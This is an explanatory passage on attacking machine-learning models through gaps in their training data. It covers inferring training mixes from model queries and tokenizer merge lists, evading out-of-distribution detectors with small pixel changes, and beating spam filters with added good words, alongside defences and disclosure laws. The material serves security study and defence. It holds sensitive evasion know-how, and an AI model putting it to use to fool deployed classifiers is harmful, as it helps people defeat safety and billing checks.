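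A model that had learned to recognize gender only from white people's faces made more errors on other faces, with 79% accuracy compared with 85% on white faces. For this model, comparing accuracy on the two groups detected the imbalance 99% of the time, while the more elaborate audit detected it 64% of the time. An attacker cares about errors, so the simple comparison is usually the better tool.

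Juarez and colleagues argue that a company can't reliably tell when someone is auditing its model, because the audit doesn't need an abnormal number of queries and the queries look like ordinary use. An attacker who used this method would be just as hard to detect.

### Combining one attack with another

*SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 papers in which one attack made another more effective. For example, someone searching for an input that fools a model may send it thousands of queries and discard most of the answers. Someone else could use those answers to train a copy of the model.

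For attacks on a finished model, the survey lists four things one attacker can pass to another: data that overlap with the training set, knowledge of the training distribution, a model that behaves like the target, and the target's architecture. Duddu and colleagues predict that two attacks can be combined if one produces something the other needs.

By this reasoning, distribution inference should help with evasion, because an attacker who learned the proportions of the training data could collect data with the same mix and train a better stand-in model. But the survey lists this combination as unexplored, and it isn't among the five combinations the team tested. The prediction also applies to stand-ins used to find noise that fools the model, not to choosing inputs that fall in gaps in the training data. Li, Guo and Chen built effective stand-ins from about 20 pictures, so knowing the exact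 mix might not help much.

The team tested whether other attacks improve distribution inference. They trained 128 shadow models on small sets of face photographs and gave each model the same 500 query images. The attack had to distinguish training data split evenly by sex from data split 90 to 10, and it was right only 60–63% of the time. When the team replaced three-quarters of the attacker's own data with records reconstructed from the target's training set, accuracy rose to 71–88%. However, the reconstruction required access to the model's internals, and anyone with that access has more direct ways to find errors.

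Another test required only queries to the target model. The team trained shadow models on the target's answers to copy it, then used these copies for distribution inference. On celebrity faces, accuracy at distinguishing a 45% share from a 55% share rose from 70% to at least 98%. Distribution inference can therefore detect quite small differences in a proportion, but the attacker must specify the property and the two candidate values in advance.

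### Recovering the mix from a tokenizer

Tokenizers can reveal the composition of their training text without any queries to the model. Developers often publish them, even for closed models, so that customers can estimate what a request will cost. Many include an ordered list of the merges that built the vocabulary. Each merge joined the pair of adjacent tokens that was most frequent in the training text at that step.

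Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use this order to estimate how much of the training text came from each language or source. They begin with sample text for each category and replay the merges on it, counting the pairs at every step. If category i made up a share αᵢ of the training text, and the tokenizer merged pair m at some step, then

Σ αᵢ · cᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢ · cᵢ(p) for every other pair p,

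where cᵢ(p) is the frequency of pair p in category i at that step.

Suppose the training text mixed English and computer code, and the next merge joined a semicolon to a line break. In the samples, this pair occurs 40 times per 10,000 pairs in code and never in English. The pair "wh" occurs 5 times in code and 20 times in English. Let α be the share of code in the text. The merged pair must be at least as common as "wh", so 40α ≥ 5α + 20(1 − α), which means α is at least 36%. If the tokenizer had merged "wh" first, α would be at most 36%. Comparing each of thousands of merges with many other pairs can narrow α to a very small range.

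Finding shares that satisfy many such inequalities is a linear program, a standard type of problem that software can solve efficiently. The samples are not the tokenizer's actual training text, so their counts are slightly off and the inequalities may contradict one another. The program therefore finds the shares that violate them least in total. The hardest cases took up to a day to solve.

Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known data mixes. The table shows their results converted to typical errors in percentage points.

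| Mix | Sample text | Typical error | Error from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 human languages | same source as the training text | 0.015 | 12 |
| 10 programming languages | same source | 0.07 | 12 |
| 5 kinds of English text | same source | 1.3 | 20 |
| 10 human languages | different source | 1.7 | 12 |

This is far more precise than distribution inference from a model's answers. The last row is closer to a real attack, because outsiders seldom know exactly where a developer got its text. In that test, the tokenizers were trained on web pages, but the attacker had only Wikipedia articles.

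The team then applied the method to commercial tokenizers. They estimated that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, compared with 3.2% for GPT-3.5's. An early Claude tokenizer was trained mostly on code. For the first Llama model, the estimated shares of Chinese, Arabic and Hindi were all 0.0%.

The zero estimates for Llama reveal gaps that outsiders found without the dataset, but these gaps are very broad and easy to guess from Llama's documentation, which said that its Wikipedia text covered 20 languages in the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. The method can only estimate categories for which the attacker has sample text. Given samples of medical writing as a category, it could show that a tokenizer was trained on little of it, but it couldn't show that documents about a particular drug were missing.

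A tokenizer's training text may also differ from the model's. Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23.1% of the text for Llama's tokenizer, while Meta reported 4.5% for the model. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, so those merges reflect OpenAI's choice of text, not Meta's.

Developers could reveal less by publishing the vocabulary without the ordered list of merges. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a language model can do without this list and notes that the vocabulary alone is harder to exploit.

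But the vocabulary can still show whether a developer used a particular dataset. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) explains this with a simple model in which a string becomes a token if it occurs often enough in the training text. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 occurrences, and an unusual string occurs 400 times in the dataset and 700 times in the rest of the text. It will become a token only if the developer included the dataset. A common word would become a token either way, so its presence is not evidence that the developer used the dataset.

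One attack tests whether a tokenizer was trained on a dataset by measuring how much of the dataset consists of rare tokens and comparing the result with tokenizers trained without it. The attack needs 8 to 20 of these comparison tokenizers, while the best earlier method used 96. Removing rare tokens from the vocabulary or randomizing the order of the merges did not fully hide the dataset's use in vocabularies as large as those of commercial models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that removing infrequent tokens helps only partly and makes the tokenizer less efficient, and that larger vocabularies leak more.

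Attackers who know that a developer used a certain public dataset can study it for cues. The dataset is less useful for finding gaps, because whatever it lacks may be in another dataset the developer used.

### Data that were never really secret

An attacker often doesn't need to infer where the training data came from, because the developer has disclosed it. Meta did not release Llama's training set, but it reported that 67% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 15% from C4, a filtered version of the same archive. Most of the rest came from GitHub, Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. In 2023 the company Together used this description to publish RedPajama, an open recipe for reproducing the dataset.

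A reconstruction of the training data, like a sample of it, shows what is common more reliably than what is missing, because small differences in filtering can remove a rare subject or leave it in.

A small private collection, like the toll camera's, is harder to rebuild, but people may know how the developer gathered it. The Marines who evaded DARPA's detector had walked in front of the sensor to provide its training data. A driver who saw a crew photographing traffic every weekday afternoon could guess that few of the pictures were taken at night or on weekends.

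### What do the disclosure laws reveal?

The European Union and California both require some developers to publicly describe their training data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027.

In the European Commission's template for training data summaries, providers name large public datasets and list the top 10% of web domains by volume of scraped content, or fewer if they are small companies. They also say whether they used synthetic data or data from their users. They can give sizes very roughly, and one of the ranges for text is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

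California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, the types of data, the approximate number of data points and the collection period. Developers must also state whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material.

Neither law would apply to the toll camera's model, which is neither general-purpose nor generative. If California's law did, the developers could comply with something like "about 1,000 labeled photographs of vehicles, collected at one toll plaza from June to August." That description doesn't reveal that the dataset has no images of vans at night. Even if the developers added that it had 70 images of vans and 220 night images, a reader would expect about 15 images of vans at night.

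However, the dates would reveal a different gap, one that the developers' own table of attributes doesn't show. A set of photographs taken between June and August probably has no snow in it.

Summaries of a language model's training data could reveal more. If one large website accounts for most of what the web says about an obscure drug, a list of scraped domains might show whether the model could have learned from that site. But many rare subjects appear mainly on small sites, which a list of the largest domains leaves out. Both laws require disclosure of where data came from, but an attacker looking for gaps needs to know how often things occur together in the data.

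### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

Secrecy helps most when attackers can't test the model. Suppose the van driver has thought of ten ways to fool the toll camera, and only driving at night works, with a 60% success rate. A driver who picks one at random has a 6% chance of succeeding on the first attempt. Someone who has read the training data would narrow the choice to night driving and roof loads, and have a 30% chance. If they also noticed that every night image shows a car, they would choose night and have a 60% chance.

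If the driver can test photographs on a copy of the camera, this advantage largely disappears, because trying all ten ideas takes only a few dozen photographs. So a company that hides its dataset but sells unlimited access to its model gains little protection against someone who already has a short list of ideas. Secrecy helps more against gaps that nobody would think to test, like the rings of stones that defeated KataGo.

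Developers also have commercial and privacy reasons to keep data secret. In December 2025 xAI sued to block California's law, arguing that it would force the company to give away trade secrets. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, counts the leakage of training data as a harm in itself. If a model learned from records of loan defaults, for instance, merely revealing that someone's record was in the training set would expose their financial history.

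Publishing the dataset lets outsiders look for gaps the developer has missed, as researchers have done with Ai2's open releases. Juarez and colleagues add that evidence about the data makes a complaint harder to dismiss. A company can respond to evidence that its model is less accurate for one group by saying that the task is harder for that group, but evidence that the group was missing from the training data gives the company something specific to fix.

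Attackers can see the gaps in a published dataset as easily as honest reviewers can, and those gaps remain until the developer retrains the model. Publication therefore improves security only if honest reviewers look at the data and the developer acts on what they report. If only attackers would study an obscure dataset, keeping it secret would be safer.

One weakness of secrecy is that a leak is hard to undo. Cryptographers have long advised designing systems that stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key, because a key is easy to replace. To replace a leaked training set, the developer has to collect new data and retrain the model, and until then every gap in the original data is exposed.

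Few of these arguments for disclosure or secrecy are about attackers who look for gaps. xAI's complaint concerns trade secrets, and Kiribuchi and colleagues are concerned with confidentiality. Juarez and colleagues want companies to answer for unfair models, and Hayase and colleagues hope their method will help outsiders audit training data for bias, safety and copyright problems. Sadler comes closer to a security argument for secrecy when he warns that he could fool a system if he knew its data. California's law exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, as well as some national security systems, which suggests legislators saw some risk in disclosure.

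A developer can also let outside auditors search the data under a confidentiality agreement. Software companies similarly ask researchers to report security flaws privately and wait for a fix before publishing. A confidential audit gives honest reviewers a head start over attackers, but the public has to trust that the auditors looked carefully and that the developer fixed what they found.

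## Which defences close the gaps or guard them?

The toll camera's developers could fill both gaps in their data by photographing more vans. At a threshold of 30 images, they need 30 more photographs of vans at night and 20 more of vans with roof loads. A photograph of a van with a roof load at night counts toward both, so they need only 30 new photographs instead of 50. Twenty would show vans with roof loads at night, and ten would show vans without roof loads at night.

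Asudeh and colleagues study this problem for any number of attributes. The developer picks a level λ, and the goal is to find the smallest set of new examples that covers every realistic pattern that fixes λ or fewer attributes. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. They therefore use a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly picks the combination of values that covers the most remaining gaps until none are left. The resulting set can be larger than the smallest possible one, but only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of gaps.

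The algorithm also applies the expert's validation rules, so it recommends only realistic combinations. The criminal defendants' data had 19 gaps that fixed only two attributes. To cover the realistic ones, the algorithm recommended adding five kinds of people, such as widowed Hispanic people between 20 and 40.

Asudeh and colleagues then tested whether filling a gap improves a model. They set aside 20 of the 100 Hispanic women in the defendants' data for testing, then trained a simple model to predict reoffending with 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the others in the training set. With none, the model was right less than half the time on the test women. Its accuracy on them rose as the team added more Hispanic women to the training set, with smaller gains after about 40, while overall accuracy stayed at 76%. Each test woman counts for 5 percentage points, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

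Filling the broad gaps leaves narrower ones. The 30 new photographs cover every pair of values in the toll camera's data, but the three full combinations that had fewer than 30 images still do. Covering those as well would take 80 photographs instead of 30. With more attributes, covering every full combination soon becomes impractical, and Asudeh and colleagues accept that developers may leave narrow gaps open. An attacker who can arrange several conditions at once can still use those gaps.

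Reaching the threshold may not be enough either, as with the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset. Developers should also compare each class's share of the images across conditions. After the repair, vans make up 12% of the toll camera's night images and 9% of its day images, so darkness is no longer a cue for "car". But if the developers took all the new photographs on one wet evening, rain could become a cue for "van".

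### Generated examples

Developers who can't find enough real examples can generate artificial ones. For text, they can have a language model rephrase existing examples, mix them, or alter a detail that changes the label. *AIA²* (2026), a paper on generating such examples, points out that these methods lack a way to find hidden groups with too few examples and generate text for them. Without a list of gaps, a developer may mostly generate more of what the dataset already has.

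A generator can fill a gap only if it learned about the missing cases from other data. Suppose the developers trained one on the toll camera's original 1,000 photographs, none of which shows a van at night. It might darken a daytime van and leave out the glare of the headlights, or draw something closer to a car, which the developers would then label "van". The count of vans at night would pass 30 and the table would no longer show a gap, but the model would still not have learned what real vans at night look like. If the developers instead used a generator trained on millions of web images, those images would probably include vans at night, but perhaps not the kinds that use this toll plaza.

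Alcorn and colleagues had a similar problem. They retrained AlexNet on rendered pictures, but this did little to help it recognize other objects of the same kinds, probably because their 3D models covered too few designs. Even if developers train on generated examples, they need to test on some real examples of the missing group to catch such failures.

### Giving small groups more weight

If a group is small but not missing, developers can make its examples count for more during training. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, looks for the weights θ that solve

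min over θ of max over g of [ (1/n_g) Σ L(x, y; θ), summed over the n_g training examples in group g ],

where L is the model's loss on an example x with label y.

Suppose one version of the toll camera's model has a loss of 0.1 on cars and 2.0 on vans, and another has 0.3 on cars and 0.6 on vans. With 93% cars, the average losses are 0.23 and 0.32, so the first version is better by the standard measure. Group DRO compares their losses on their worst groups, 2.0 and 0.6, and selects the second version.

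Sagawa and colleagues note that this is the same as minimizing the loss under the worst possible mix of the groups, because that mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. This suits a developer who expects attackers, since attackers choose which group their inputs come from.

The method also reduced errors caused by cues in text. In MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs behind the HANS tests, words such as "nobody" and "never" often accompany contradictions. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs combined such a word with a second sentence that follows from the first. With early stopping, group DRO raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%.

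Group DRO needs examples from each group as well as group labels. It can't help with vans at night, because the original data has no images of them to give more weight to.

Group DRO can also harm a group that the developers didn't label. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that, however the data is divided into groups, there is at least one group whose omission from the labels has one of two results. Either standard training already does as well as group DRO on the labeled groups, or group DRO could choose a solution that does worse on the omitted group than standard training does.

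The second result is easiest to see when group DRO lowers the loss on every labeled group. Standard training gives the lowest average loss over everyone, so if the loss falls for the labeled groups, it must rise for the omitted group. If the labeled groups make up 90% of the data and their average loss falls by 0.01, the average loss on the other 10% must rise by at least 0.09. The proof doesn't show that the loss rises for every omitted group.

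### Groups that nobody labeled

*Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on hidden groups in medical images, describes some methods for helping small groups without labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a model briefly, then gives more weight in a second round to the examples the model got wrong, on the assumption that they belong to small groups. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) keeps most of a normally trained network and retrains only the last layer on balanced data.

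In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 training methods on 12 datasets. In the hardest setting, developers have no group labels at all, so methods such as group DRO and DFR can balance only the classes. The table shows worst-group accuracy in that setting for six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Main problem | Standard training | Group DRO | Best method |
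|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | misleading cue | 69.1% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | misleading cue | 57.6% | 68.3% | 74.1% |
| MNLI | rare attribute | 66.4% | 64.1% | 66.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | rare attribute | 68.6% | 67.4% | 68.7% |
| ImageNetBG | missing attribute | 76.8% | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| Living17 | missing attribute | 27.7% | 31.1% | 33.1% |

The methods helped a lot on datasets with misleading cues and on others with rare classes. Yang and colleagues found little improvement for rare attributes and none overall for missing ones. Living17, which tests models on kinds of animals missing from the training set, is a partial exception, but even the best method got two-thirds of its worst group wrong. Mixup, which blends pairs of real examples into artificial ones, raised the average over all 12 datasets only from 59.9% to 60.0%.

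Another of their experiments suggests why. Balancing the data for the last layer alone improved worst-group accuracy by about 8% when the problem was a misleading cue, but not at all when an attribute was rare or missing. A network trained on Waterbirds apparently learns to recognize the birds but relies too much on the background in its last layer. When an attribute is rare or missing, the network may not have learned the features it needs, and reweighting the last layer can't add them. Pretraining on larger and more varied image collections did consistently improve worst-group accuracy.

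Yang and colleagues found that models with better worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's answers of a given kind that are correct. For example, a toll camera that answers "van" more readily would catch more vans at night but also overcharge more car drivers.

Developers without group labels can at least choose among versions of a model by accuracy on the class each version classifies worst, such as vans. In six of the datasets, the version chosen this way had worst-group accuracy only 1.8 percentage points below that of the best available version on average. The version chosen by overall accuracy was 15 points below.

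More recent methods do better on hidden groups. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports higher worst-group accuracy with no group labels than JTT achieved when it used labels to choose the final version. MARLA, a method from Gourabathina and colleagues, finds the directions in the embeddings where a trained model's errors concentrate and corrects the model's answers only along those directions. Without group labels, it had the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. It gained 6.1 points over standard training on a set of intensive-care records but only 0.9 on a registry of heart patients, where JTT did substantially worse than standard training.

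Comparisons like these can make a method look more independent of group labels than it is. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), even the methods that trained without group labels used them to choose the final version of the model. All these methods also need some examples of the hidden group, because they look for errors on data the developers already have.

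An attacker may also find a weakness inside a group that the developers have protected. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this by changing the makeup of the smallest group, such as the mix of bird species in Waterbirds. Most existing methods lost noticeable worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, one method that had done slightly better than the paper's own on the original data dropped by about 35%.

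### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

Instead of fixing the model, developers can add a detector that refuses inputs unlike the training data or sends them to a person. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, describe several scores that such detectors use. One is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's embedding z lies from the center of each class k:

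D_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k).

Here μ_k is the average embedding of class k, and Σ is a matrix describing how widely the embeddings normally spread in each direction. The detector rejects an input if its distance to the nearest class is above a cutoff.

If each embedding were a single number, the distance formula would be the squared difference from the class center, divided by the variance. Suppose the values for cars and vans follow bell curves centered on 0 and 10, each with a variance of 4. A cutoff of 3.84 then passes about 95% of each class. An image at 5 has a distance of 6.25 from both classes, so the detector rejects it. But if the network produces similar embeddings for vans and cars at night, a van's embedding might be 1. Its distance from the cars is then only 0.25, so the detector accepts it and the camera charges the car toll.

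A detector also turns away honest users. If 10,000 vehicles pass a toll plaza each day, a cutoff that passes 95% of familiar inputs flags about 500 familiar vehicles. If it also flags 80 of the 100 vans that pass at night, those vans make up only 14% of the flagged vehicles, but an honest van driver is flagged 80% of the time at night, compared with 5% for everyone else. A toll clerk can check the photograph, but if a bank's face recognition refused unfamiliar faces, the people it locked out would often belong to the groups missing from its training data.

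Attackers can also fool the detector. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) showed in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* that small changes to an image could defeat leading detectors. Their defence, ALOE, trains the network on altered versions of both familiar and unfamiliar images, and they reported large improvements.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested ALOE and other defended detectors with stronger attacks. Earlier tests had often used very small changes, left the familiar images alone, or attacked the classifier instead of the detector. The new attacks changed each pixel in both familiar and unfamiliar images by up to 8/255 of the brightness range and targeted the detector's score. On CIFAR-10, almost all the detectors did worse than random guessing.

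The team trained its own detector, ATD, on artificial embeddings of unfamiliar inputs and on altered real images. ATD clearly outperformed the other detectors under attack. But the team found, in a simplified example, that making a detector more robust on unfamiliar inputs can make it less robust on familiar ones.

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, introduced the statistical indistinguishability attack, which searches for noise that makes the embeddings of altered images follow the same distribution as those of natural images. It does this at every layer of the network, because they found that matching one layer can leave the images easy to detect at another.

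Kaya and colleagues tested ReAct, a detector that limits how strongly a network's units can respond. With a cutoff that passed 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ReAct mistakenly accepted 19% of photographs of house numbers. After they changed each pixel in the photographs by at most 1% of the brightness range, ReAct accepted 95% of them, so it could no longer tell them apart from CIFAR-10 images.

In that test, the attackers had the model's weights. Attackers with only the training data would need to build the attack on a substitute model, and it works less well when transferred from one model to another. In a related test with ordinary adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, 97% of the altered images fooled the model they were made for, and detectors that examined images in batches of 100 caught at most 3% of the batches. Images made on one network and used against another of the same design succeeded only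 46% of the time, and the best detector caught 84% of the batches.

These attacks date from 2022, and researchers are still developing detectors meant to withstand them, such as the one in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026). Even a detector that resisted all added noise would miss a van at night whose embedding already lies among those of cars.

### Retraining on attacks

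Developers can also learn from attacks that succeed. Lowd and Meek's preliminary test suggested that retraining a spam filter largely restores its performance against a known list of good words. In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) studied this in more detail with 36,674 messages sorted by date. They trained each filter on one period and tested it on the next, after adding words common in legitimate mail to half of the test spam.

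For retraining, Jorgensen and colleagues added 10 good words to half of the training spam. The table shows the share of spam that each filter caught, with the cutoff set so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam. The last column is calculated from the percentage changes they report.

| Filter | No attack | 500 good words added | 500 words, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% | 75% |
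| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% | 69% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% | 66% |
| Split-term filter | 96.3% | 92.7% | 88% |

Because half of the spam had no added words, a rate near 50% means that nearly all of the disguised spam got through. Retraining helped the three ordinary filters considerably. When the team put 30 or more good words in the training messages, adding such words to spam made the filters more likely to catch it, because the words had become a sign of spam.

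Jorgensen and colleagues also simulated a spammer who knew the exact training set and which words the filter used, by adding every good word from that training set to every spam message. The three ordinary filters caught less than 6% of the spam. Retraining on messages with the same words completely undid the damage for every filter except naive Bayes. But the researchers stress that this works only if the next attack uses the same words, which nobody can guarantee.

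The split-term filter resists the attack without retraining. It sorts a message's words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking groups, judges each group separately, and blocks the message if any group looks like spam, so adding legitimate-looking words can't outweigh the spam-like ones. Even so, it caught only 74% of the spam when the attacker knew the training set. A filter that ignored legitimate-looking words was immune to added ones, but it never caught more than about 76% of ordinary spam at an acceptable error rate.

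Retraining shortens the time an attack keeps working, because developers can add each successful attack to the training data. But they first have to notice it, and a van driver who is charged the lower car toll won't complain. If clerks check a random 1% of the 10,000 vehicles that pass each day, they will find about one night-time van a day and need a month to collect 30. Developers who already know about the gap could photograph 30 in one night.

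Training a model on attacks also gives attackers some influence over its training data. Jorgensen and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers used this influence to damage filters, even though every message was correctly labelled. Attempts to evade a model can therefore end up poisoning it, so developers should check suspicious examples before adding them to the training data.

### Many gaps to defend, one to attack

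Developers can find the same gaps as an attacker who has their data, and they can test the model on each one without having to avoid detection or pay for queries. Since they have the weights, they can measure how differently the model represents two groups, start with the gaps most likely to cause errors, and skip any that turn out to be harmless.

Testing still takes many examples. If the model gets all 30 test photographs from a gap right, its true error rate there could still be almost 10%. Checking all 65 gaps in the defendants' data this way would take 1,950 examples, many of them from groups that are hard to find.

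Suppose the developers have dealt with all 65 gaps, but each still has an independent 5% chance of causing frequent errors. The chance that at least one does is then 96%. An attacker who has only the data can't tell which gaps are still weak, so their first pick has a 5% chance of being one. An attacker who can also query the model could try five examples from each gap and would probably find a weak one within 325 queries. Repairing most of the gaps therefore protects a model much better if the developers also limit outsiders' ability to test it.

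Neither a coverage repair nor group DRO would address gaps in attributes that nobody recorded, such as snow in the toll camera's data. A check that doesn't depend on the photographs can help. For example, the toll system could look up each license plate in the vehicle registry and flag any van that the camera classifies as a car, whether darkness, a roof load or snow caused the error. A driver could still get around this check with false plates, but knowing the camera's training data wouldn't help them do it.
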